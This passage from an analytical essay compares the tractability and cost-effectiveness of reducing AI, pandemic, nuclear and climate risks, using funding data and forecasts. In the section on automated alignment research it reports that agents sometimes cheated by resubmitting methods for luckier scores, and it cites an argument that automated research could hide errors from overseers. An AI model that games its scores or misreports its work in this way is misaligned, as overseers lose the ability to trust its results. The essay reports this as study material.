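|---|---|---|---|
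| US productivity | Statistical model fitted to 66 yearly changes | 0.25 | 1.19 times |
| US productivity | Bloom and colleagues' figures | 0.32 | 1.25 times |
| Stockfish, a chess program | Statistical model | 0.83 | 1.8 times |
| Stockfish | Dividing growth rates | 2.4 | 5.3 times |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | One observation and a prior | 1.1 (90% range 0.25–3.1) | 2.1 times |
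| Computer vision | One observation and a prior | 1.4 (90% range 0.8–2.4) | 2.7 times |

So doubling the number of American researchers would eventually raise productivity by about 19% to 25%.

The two Stockfish figures differ by a factor of three because dividing growth rates works well only when effort and output have both grown exponentially for a long time. The same method produced the misleading 83% learning rate for milk production.

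A more basic problem is that the US data barely show that research effort affects productivity at all. Effort and productivity rose together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of data contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent years would. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out a λ of zero, in which case productivity would have grown just as fast whatever researchers did. They could rule it out for Stockfish, but people may have put in more effort when the program looked promising. To correct for that, they needed an *instrument*, something that affected progress only by changing effort, and they didn't find a suitable one.

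The quantity r also differs from s. If a risk were inversely proportional to A, an r of 0.25 would mean an s of 16%, but nobody has shown that any catastrophic risk follows this relationship.

### The growth of AI safety

The most recent count of AI safety staff, from 2025, found about 1,100 full-time workers, compared with about 400 in 2022. Funding and published research have grown faster:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Doublings |
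|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 300 (2022) | 600 (2025) | 1.0 |
| Non-technical staff | 100 (2022) | 500 (2025) | 2.3 |
| All staff | 400 (2022) | 1,100 (2025) | 1.5 |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding | $46 million (2023) | $351 million (2025) | 2.9 |
| Total from 13 funders | $570 million (2025) | $1.85 billion (2026, expected) | 1.7 |
| Safety papers accepted at three machine learning conferences | 48 (2022) | 744 (2025) | 4.0 |

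The $46 million comes from a funding overview that Longterm Wiki quotes, and the later sums come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund says many of its numbers are best guesses, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives to another. The 2026 total also includes $1 billion that Coefficient Giving is allocating to catastrophic risks in general, so these figures overstate the growth in AI safety funding.

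Coefficient Giving's funding rose more than sevenfold in two years, while the field's staff less than tripled in three. Some of the money will pay for people whom organisations haven't hired yet, and some goes on computing power or higher salaries. Erdil and colleagues warn that, in research generally, doubling a budget doesn't necessarily double the useful work. Most of the growth in papers, meanwhile, is coming from people outside the staff count, since only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available text had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder.

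Estimates of the risk have changed much less. The research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 how likely the long-run effects of advanced AI were to be extremely bad, with human extinction as an example. The median answer was 5% each time. Over roughly the same period, the field grew from fewer than 100 people in 2017, by Wiblin's count, to about 400 in 2022, which is at least two doublings.

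### Why a flat estimate doesn't mean that s is zero

AI systems became far more capable over those years, so the danger might have grown if nobody had joined the field. Let g be the factor by which the risk would have changed without the extra effort. If returns are constant-proportion and the actual risk stayed flat over two doublings, then g × (1 − s)² = 1. The value of s depends entirely on g:

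| Change in risk without the extra effort | Implied s |
|---|---|
| 10% fall | −5% |
| None | 0% |
| 2% rise | 1% |
| 10% rise | 5% |
| Doubling | 29% |

No one has measured g, so the flat estimate is consistent with safety work having done harm, with Wiblin's 1%, and with returns well above Kwa's 10% baseline.

The survey answers are also a poor measure of the risk at the time. A researcher who gave 5% in 2016 was presumably allowing for others' later safety work. If the field then grew as expected, the researcher would have no reason to lower the estimate, even if the work was extremely effective. Only unexpected growth or unexpectedly good results should have changed the answer.

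Money for AI safety also tends to arrive when AI is advancing quickly. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of funding depended on two stock market listings. Austin Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* what would happen to the field if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. He suspected that the donors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation were heavily exposed to such a crash. A commenter suggested that safety funding might also be worth much less in that world. If so, safety budgets and risk will rise and fall together, and a simple comparison across years could make safety spending appear to cause the risk.

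### A fall in nuclear funding and a surge in pandemic spending

The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of nuclear security, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. If s is large, the foundation's departure should have raised the risk, by an amount that depends on whether s applies to private funding or to total spending. If private funding fell from $50 million a year to the $30 million that 80,000 Hours estimates, the loss reversed 0.74 of a doubling, and an s of 10% would imply an 8% rise in risk. Against total spending of about $1 billion a year, the same loss reverses only 0.03 of a doubling, and the same s would imply a 0.3% rise.

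Neither change would be visible, because Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, while MacArthur was winding down its grants, and the war probably changed the risk by much more than the loss of $20 million could. The foundation left after an outside evaluation cast doubt on whether its programme could reach its main goal, so the lost money may have been funding work that was less tractable than average.

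A fall in funding may not undo what an equal rise achieved. Treaties and published research remain after a budget cut, so the damage could take years to appear. Experienced staff who leave for other careers may not return when funding is restored.

Governments spent more on vaccines, tests and treatments because COVID-19 had begun to spread, so a chart of spending against deaths would show both rising together. The spending clearly didn't cause the deaths, but it is easier to mistake a response for a cause when the danger is harder to see.

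The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that the money achieved something. Companies developed them in under a year, whereas earlier vaccines had usually taken many years. Governments helped by paying for doses and factories before the trials had finished. Scientists had also studied mRNA vaccines and related coronaviruses for decades, so the speed was due to that earlier work as well as the surge in spending.

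Preparation for the next pandemic grew much less than the emergency response to COVID-19. President Biden's request for preparedness funding came to about $17.6 billion a year, about two and a half doublings from the $3 billion the United States spent on biosecurity in 2019, but Congress never provided most of it. Counting all COVID-19 spending as an increase in biosecurity would therefore overstate the growth in effort against future pandemics, especially engineered ones.

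### Automated researchers on measurable tasks

Researchers can observe returns more directly when a task has a score and is easy to repeat. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small language models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs).

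Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could then see what the other agents had tried and start again. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed, averaged over three to five tests. A separate check disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

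Scores rose over successive attempts for all ten faults. For every fault, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise followed a bell curve, the winner would look about 2.6 standard deviations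 better than it was. Going from 75 attempts to 150 would add about a quarter of a standard deviation with no real progress. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

The experiment is good evidence that more attempts can produce better methods when feedback is fast and reliable. Attempts are cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computing power for training, while the human researchers received $150. But Chen and colleagues didn't estimate the gain per doubling of effort, and the agents stopped once their scores levelled off. Starting the agents from human ideas made no clear difference.

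In a test closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% in simulated conversations designed to provoke the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

None of these scores measures a reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Chen and colleagues call their tests proxies for how models behave in use, and they didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Agents also can't improve a score for a fault nobody has discovered. Some faults may appear only when an AI system works for days, which would make each attempt to fix them slow and expensive.

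*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem with tasks that people can't easily check. Automated research might look convincing but contain serious errors that neither humans nor other agents notice, which would make developers confident in an unsafe system. If that confidence led them to release it, the additional research effort would have increased the risk, even though every test score had improved.

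### What it would take to measure s

The ideal experiment would take many similar worlds, double the effort against a risk in a random half of them, and count the catastrophes in each group. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and doubling the effort removes a tenth of that risk. Even this experiment would then need about 150,000 years of observations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

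Researchers cannot compare our world with one where funding was different, and funders respond to the dangers they see. A natural experiment would need a change in funding unrelated to both the danger and how promising the work looked. A donor's unexpected death might cause such a change, but researchers would still need to observe the risk before and after it, and for these catastrophes they have only people's estimates.

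Funders could run smaller experiments on results they can observe. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on AI risk, recommended about $63 million across 115 grants in its main 2026 round, according to Manifund. A fund like this could draw lots among applications near its cut-off, then compare how many useful safety methods the winners and losers produced over the next few years. Losers might find money elsewhere or use the winners' published results, and either would make the grants look less effective than they were. The comparison would also measure only the effect of one more grant. It wouldn't show how much returns would fall if the whole field doubled, which would mean funding weaker applications and competing for the same experienced staff.

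## How far rankings of causes depend on tractability

Nobody has measured s for AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate change, so a ranking of the four can't rest on known values of s. It is still possible to work out how wrong an assumed s would have to be before the order changed. In the three-factor formula, the risk that an extra dollar removes is proportional to

P × s / R

where P is the probability of an existential catastrophe.

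### Ranking the risks with equal tractability

Ord estimated P for all four risks in *The Precipice* (2020), where he put the total risk from all causes at about 1 in 6 over the next century. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament produced contrasting estimates for three of them. The institute and Rose Hadshar report the superforecasters' medians and the AI experts' 3%. The nuclear experts' figure comes from a reader's comment on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

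| Risk | Yearly spending (R) | Ord: existential catastrophe within about 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts on each risk: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $570 million | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemics | $1.5 billion | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Climate change | $100 billion | 0.1% | Not available | Not available |

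The AI spending figure is Manifund's total for 2025. The other spending figures come from 80,000 Hours. The one for pandemics is the midpoint of its range, and the one for climate covers government and grant funding. Ord's estimates cover every kind of existential catastrophe, while the tournament counted only a fall in population below 5,000, so the figures are safer to compare within a column than across columns.

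If s is the same for every risk, it cancels, and only P/R matters. Setting nuclear war at 1 in each column, the next dollar is worth:

| Risk | Ord | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 175 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| Engineered pandemics | 22 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| Nuclear war | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Climate change | 0.01 | – | – |

(Spending is yearly and the probabilities cover most of a century, so this assumes that a doubled budget would last equally long for each risk.)

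AI comes first in all three columns, while pandemics and nuclear war swap second and third place. Climate change is last on Ord's figures only because of R, since he gives it the same probability as nuclear war. The missing climate forecasts probably don't matter much for the comparison with nuclear war. To match nuclear war on the superforecasters' figures, climate change would need a 7.4% chance of causing extinction, and the superforecasters gave only 1% for all causes together.

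The tournament's participants also said how they would divide money and labour, which is a rough check on the formula. Hadshar and the institute report that both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers' time. Participants then divided $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody had yet spent anything on these risks. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest share of this money to nuclear war. This makes sense if they were allowing for neglectedness, because AI loses the advantage of being a small field when every field starts from zero. They also thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 (4%, compared with 2.13%).

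### Break-even tractability

Two problems, A and B, offer equal returns when

s_B / s_A = (P_A / R_A) / (P_B / R_B)

The right-hand side is the number of times more tractable B must be to catch up with A. For each pair:

| Leader on Ord's figures, and rival | Ord | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, pandemics | 7.9 | 100 | 7.9 |
| AI, nuclear war | 175 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| AI, climate change | 17,500 | – | – |
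| Pandemics, nuclear war | 22 | Nuclear war leads by 11 | 1.2 |
| Pandemics, climate change | 2,200 | – | – |
| Nuclear war, climate change | 100 | – | – |

Every gap in the last two columns lies within the hundredfold range that Kwa considers normal, though the gap between AI and pandemics on the superforecasters' figures is right at the edge of it. Anyone who accepts the tournament's probabilities therefore needs a reason to think s is similar across the three risks before ranking them, because differences in s could put them in any order.

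With Ord's figures, it takes larger differences in tractability to change the ranking. If s is 1% for AI, it must be 7.9% for pandemics to match AI, which is easy to believe. Nuclear war would need 175%, which is impossible. It could rank above AI only if work on AI were less tractable than Kwa's range allows. For example, someone who put s at 0.05% for AI and 10% for nuclear war would rank nuclear war slightly higher. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* makes an exception for problems without a plan of attack, so someone who thinks alignment research has no such plan could consistently hold both estimates.

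Even if doubling climate spending solved the whole problem, climate change would overtake AI only if s for AI were below 0.006%. Jones's spending function does put s for AI below that at today's budget. But its returns are nearly constant at first, which makes s small for any small field. If both risks followed his curve, neglectedness would not affect the comparison, and AI would still lead by 100 to 1, the ratio of Ord's probabilities.

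### Which input changes the order most

The ranking of pandemics and nuclear war depends most on the probability assigned to each. Ord thinks an engineered pandemic is 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while superforecasters think nuclear war is about seven times as likely as a pandemic to cause extinction. Switching from Ord's estimates to the superforecasters' changes the ratio between the two risks about 250-fold, which is more than the difference between the ends of Kwa's tractability range.

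Disagreement about the general level of danger matters less, because raising or lowering every risk by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. But the gap between the superforecasters' figures and Ord's varies widely by risk. The superforecasters' figures are 26 times lower for AI and over 300 times lower for pandemics, but only 1.4 times lower for nuclear war.

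Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be a factor of three too high or too low. If he has overestimated AI risk and underestimated pandemic risk by that much, the ratio between them shifts ninefold, and pandemics move into first place with no change in s. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA suspected that Ord was overconfident even with this caveat. He also couldn't tell whether the 1 in 10 for AI covered only systems pursuing their own goals, or also deliberate misuse by people and accidents caused by well-meaning systems. If it covers all three, R should include work against all three.

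The forecasters' record helps little in choosing between the columns. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument didn't materially change either side's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* then found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Accuracy on these short-range questions may not carry over to estimating the chance of extinction by 2100. The experts were also not a neutral sample of their fields, since about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

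The forecasts are also four years old, which is a long time for AI. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median for extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. A reader who is confident that it will arrive by then could multiply the AI figure by about 4.4, which would increase AI's lead over nuclear war from 9-fold to 40-fold.

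The format in which people give their estimates may matter more than any of this. When the institute asked the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, but another commenter replied that even a much weaker effect could change the participants' estimates a lot. The ranking of causes would stay the same if the wording lowered every estimate by the same factor, but it might affect estimates for an unfamiliar danger like AI and a familiar one like nuclear war differently.

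R matters most for climate change, which would tie with nuclear war on Ord's figures if both received equal spending. Nuclear war can also rank first, depending on how R is defined. If R counts only philanthropy, which gives nuclear security $30 million a year, nuclear war scores 3.7 times as high as AI on the superforecasters' figures, provided s stays the same. But s should be much lower for that smaller budget, unless philanthropists' dollars are far more useful than average.

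Tractability could change the ranking as much as either of the other inputs, but it rarely does because the published ratings differ little between the risks. Its main effect is to make the comparison less certain.

### When means and medians disagree

By definition, s is an *expected* fraction, so the formula should use the mean. People who give a best guess may be giving their median, which can be much lower than the mean.

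Suppose that s follows a *lognormal* distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a median of 1% and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). About two thirds of the probability then lies between 0.1% and 10%. If σ is the standard deviation in orders of magnitude,

mean / median = e^((σ × ln 10)² / 2)

This is about 14 when σ is 1, so the mean is 14%. It is only 1.9 when σ is 0.5, and almost 400 when σ is 1.5.

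The 14% mean is too high because it includes values above 100%, and no amount of money can solve more than 100% of a problem. Only about 2.3% of the curve lies above that limit, but it accounts for more than 60% of the mean. Counting each of those values as 100% lowers the mean to 7.7%.

Suppose a second problem has the same P and R, but its s is about 4% with little uncertainty. It ranks above the first problem by median (4% against 1%) but below it by mean (about 4% against 7.7%). A donor who wants to remove as much risk as possible on average should choose the first problem, even though funding the second would probably do more good.

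If s has the same spread for every risk, each mean exceeds its median by the same multiple, so ranking by mean or by median gives the same order, apart from the effect of the 100% limit. Unequal spreads can change the order. As an extreme case using Ord's figures, suppose s is exactly 1% for AI, but for pandemics has a median of 1% and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Pandemics would need a mean 7.9 times the median to rank equal with AI. Their mean is 14 times the median without the 100% limit, but only 7.7 times with it, which is slightly too low.

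### How often a lead would reverse

Let each problem's score be the logarithm of P × s / R, and suppose the estimates are unbiased, with errors that follow a bell curve. If both scores have a standard deviation of σ orders of magnitude, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the error in the gap between them has a standard deviation of

σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

Half an order of magnitude is about a factor of three, the same size as Ord's caveat. If two estimates have independent errors of that size, the gap between them is uncertain by about 0.71 orders of magnitude. A tenfold lead is 1.41 times that uncertainty, so if the errors follow a bell curve, they have about an 8% chance of reversing the ranking.

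| Standard deviation of each score | Correlation between the scores | Chance that a tenfold lead reverses | Chance that a hundredfold lead reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders | 0 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 orders | 0.5 | 2% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 order | 0 | 24% | 8% |
| 1 order | 0.5 | 16% | 2% |
| 1 order | −0.5 | 28% | 12% |
| 1.5 orders | 0 | 32% | 17% |

A ranking of two problems is more reliable when errors in their estimates are positively correlated. Someone who is too gloomy about human institutions will overestimate the danger from both AI and nuclear weapons, and much of that error cancels in the comparison. Correlated errors within one problem make the ranking less reliable. A person who exaggerates a problem's danger also tends to exaggerate its tractability and overlook existing work. If P, s and R are each uncertain by a factor of two, a tenfold lead reverses about 9% of the time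 when the errors are independent, and about 17% of the time when they tend to push the estimate of the problem's priority in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.5.

80,000 Hours treats a gap of four points, or a factor of 100, as meaningful and a gap of three or less as a close call. Under these results, that rule is very cautious if errors are half an order of magnitude, since even a three-point lead would reverse less than 2% of the time. If errors are a full order of magnitude, the rule looks sensible, since a three-point lead would reverse 14% of the time and a four-point lead 8%. Errors in s alone could easily be that large.

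AI leads its nearest rival by 1.8 points on Ord's figures, 1.9 on the superforecasters' and 1.8 on the experts'. All three are close calls under the rule. On Ord's figures, AI leads nuclear war by 4.5 points and climate change by 8.5.

A gap of 8.5 points is too large to take literally. 80,000 Hours says its scores suggest that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, but it doesn't believe the differences are that large. A very high score may be a mistake, and work on a problem that doesn't seem pressing may be useful in unexpected ways.

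Large gaps are also likely to be overestimates, because problems with extreme scores tend to have extreme errors. If the true values of different problems have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and so do the errors in estimating them, the best guess for a gap is half its apparent size in orders of magnitude. AI's lead over climate change would then fall from 17,500-fold to about 130-fold, and its lead over pandemics from 7.9-fold to 2.8-fold. Shrinking every score equally doesn't change the ranking, but it makes the choice between the top two matter much less.

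### The two-envelopes problem

If we estimate how many times better one problem is than another, instead of scoring each separately, averaging those ratios can make each problem look better than the other.

In the two envelopes puzzle, one envelope contains twice as much money as the other. You pick one and call the amount inside x. The other seems equally likely to hold 2x or x/2, which averages 1.25x, so you should apparently switch. By the same argument, you should then switch back. The mistake is using x for the smaller amount in one case and the larger in the other.

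Now suppose there are even odds that a dollar spent on AI does ten times as much good as a dollar spent on pandemics, or a tenth as much. The average ratio of AI to pandemics is (10 + 0.1)/2, or 5.05. The average ratio of pandemics to AI is also 5.05. The way out is to calculate the expected good of each in one fixed unit and only then compare them. In microdooms per million dollars:

| | AI, if AI is better | Pandemics, if AI is better | AI, if pandemics are better | Pandemics, if pandemics are better | AI, average | Pandemics, average |
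|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Second version | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.55 |

The ratios are identical in both versions, but the first is a tie and AI comes out ahead by a factor of nine in the second. An analyst therefore cannot choose between the causes from the ratios alone.

The distortion grows with uncertainty. On Ord's figures with equal s, AI scores 7.9 times as high as pandemics. If each score has an independent error of one order of magnitude and 7.9 is the median ratio, the mean ratio of AI to pandemics is about 1,600, and the mean ratio of pandemics to AI is about 25.

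Existential risks can be compared using the probability of catastrophe as a common unit, but there may be no such unit for comparing value across moral theories. Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* considers whether small brains count as much as large ones, and argues that the two envelopes problem can't be resolved in this case because no neutral scale connects the different moral theories. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* answers that people should fix the value of human welfare and measure other animals' welfare against it, since they understand welfare from their own experience.

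A donor who is unsure whether future people count faces a similar difficulty. If the donor assumes that a present life has the same value on both views, the future dominates, because it might contain vastly more lives. If the donor instead assumes that the total value of everything that matters is the same on both views, present people get far more weight, because on one view they are all that matters. Neither assumption follows from the probabilities, and the choice between them can change the ranking by more than any plausible error in s.

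### Effectiveness and backfire in Rethink Priorities' model

Rethink Priorities built a software tool, the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, partly to test whether maximising expected value puts existential risk above all other causes. Users enter the chance that a project has any effect, the chance that the effect is harmful, and the size of the benefit or harm, rather than a single s.

One set of inputs for an AI project gives it a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance of benefit and a 30% chance of harm, and the harm is 30% as large as the benefit would be. The project's expected value, as a share of the full benefit, is

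0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) = 1.6%

Removing every chance of harm would raise the project's expected net effect to only 1.9%, while raising the chance of any effect from 2.7% to 27% would multiply it by ten. With these inputs, the probability of having any effect matters far more than the possibility of backfire. But the project looks bad on balance to someone who dislikes causing harm enough to weigh harms about eight times as heavily as benefits of the same size.

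Users can change all of these settings, and some of the defaults are debatable. A commenter on *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* noticed that, by default, a large AI project was more likely to fail than a small one. The commenter had expected the large project to be more likely both to succeed and to backfire.

The same commenter asked about sample size. The tool ran 150,000 random trials by default, but according to Rethink Priorities it takes billions to see existential-risk work dominate. This is because a project's mean value can be far from its median when most of its expected value comes from a rare outcome. If that outcome has a probability of 1 in 10 million, a run of 150,000 trials has only a 1.5% chance of including it. Most runs would then rank the project too low, and the few that included the outcome would rank it far too high.

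Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* notes that it is difficult to compare models with very different levels of uncertainty. It also found that uncertainty increases over time, which gives a person who updates on evidence a reason to put less weight on longer-term estimates. For the four risks, this would reduce the weight of benefits expected late in the century relative to those expected within a decade or two.

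### Counting only people alive now

For someone who doesn't count future generations, extinction matters much less relative to other disasters. They would consider the death of everybody about ten times as bad as the death of a tenth of the population, rather than millions of times.

The superforecasters' figures allow a rough calculation. Count extinction as killing everyone, and count every lesser catastrophe as killing 10% of people, the minimum in the tournament's definition:

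| Risk | Expected share of humanity killed by 2100 | Value of the next dollar (nuclear war = 1) | Expected share killed by 2050 | Value of the next dollar (nuclear war = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.56% | 2.1 | 0.10% | 0.9 |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.09% | 0.13 | – | – |
| Nuclear war | 0.47% | 1 | 0.19% | 1 |

AI's ninefold lead over nuclear war falls to about twofold. If lesser catastrophes usually killed half of humanity instead of a tenth, the two would be almost level. Many people alive today will have died of other causes by 2100, so deaths by 2050 are probably the better measure, and on that measure nuclear war is slightly ahead. A difference of about 10% in s would reverse the order again.

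The AI experts would disagree. They gave AI a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050 and a 1.1% chance of causing extinction. Using their figures for AI alone would put AI ahead of nuclear war by a factor of about 14.

The definition of a pandemic would also need to change. Superforecasters thought natural pathogens slightly more likely than engineered ones to kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100 (1% versus 0.8%). Including natural outbreaks would more than double the probability, but much of the $130 billion the world spends on outbreaks would then count as relevant.

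While R is $100 billion, climate change would still need enormous expected harm to match nuclear war. The superforecasters' nuclear figures imply about 37 million expected deaths by 2100 in a world of 8 billion people, so with equal s, climate change would need 3.7 billion expected deaths. That comparison leaves out illness, lost income and damaged homes, which matter a great deal to people alive now and might be easier to reduce than the risk of extinction.

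In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, the economists Alexandrie and Eden (2023) use standard models of population dynamics to challenge the claim that philanthropists who give present and future people equal weight must make preventing extinction their top priority.

### Rankings and portfolios

A ranking shows where a donor's next dollar would do the most good. But a government or large foundation spends enough to change R. As its money arrives, the top-ranked problem becomes less neglected, and eventually another problem offers better returns.

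If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does equal good on every problem when each problem's total resources are proportional to its size times its tractability (P × s). Kwa's imaginary speaker relies on this when he says that a cause 300 times smaller but 100 times more tractable should get about a third as much money. Under this rule, a small change in s shifts some of the money, whereas if all the money went to the top-ranked cause, the same change would shift all of it or none.

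Suppose a funder has an extra $10 billion a year, uses Ord's probabilities and assumes that s is the same for AI and pandemics. After accounting for existing spending, the best split is about $8.5 billion for AI and $1.5 billion for pandemics. If s for AI is actually a tenth as high as for pandemics, the best split would have been $2.2 billion for AI and $7.8 billion for pandemics.

| Funder's choice | Share of the best possible result if s is equal | Share of the best possible result if s for AI is a tenth as high |
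|---|---|---|
| Everything to AI | 97% | 38% |
| $8.5 billion to AI, $1.5 billion to pandemics | 100% | 66% |

Backing only the top-ranked problem does no better than splitting the money even if the funder is right about s, and does much worse if the funder is wrong. The split also changes fairly little between sources. With equal s, AI would receive about $9.1 billion on the superforecasters' figures and $8.0 billion on the experts', although the two groups disagree about whether pandemics or nuclear war should get more of the rest.

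The advantages of splitting money between causes depend on returns diminishing over the range of spending the funder can affect. Someone giving $1,000 hardly changes a cause's total resources, so splitting the gift between two causes only moves half of it to the one they think is worse. Small donors and individual workers can still think of themselves as part of a larger group. 80,000 Hours calls this the portfolio approach. People first ask how the whole group should divide its effort, then where they have a comparative advantage.

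Comparative advantage can easily decide which cause a worker should choose. 80,000 Hours says that the best performers in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median, and it adds up to four points for personal fit. AI leads the next cause by less than two points on all three sets of probabilities. A person with an exceptional talent for vaccine research and no particular talent for AI work could therefore do more good on pandemics, even if s is the same for both causes.
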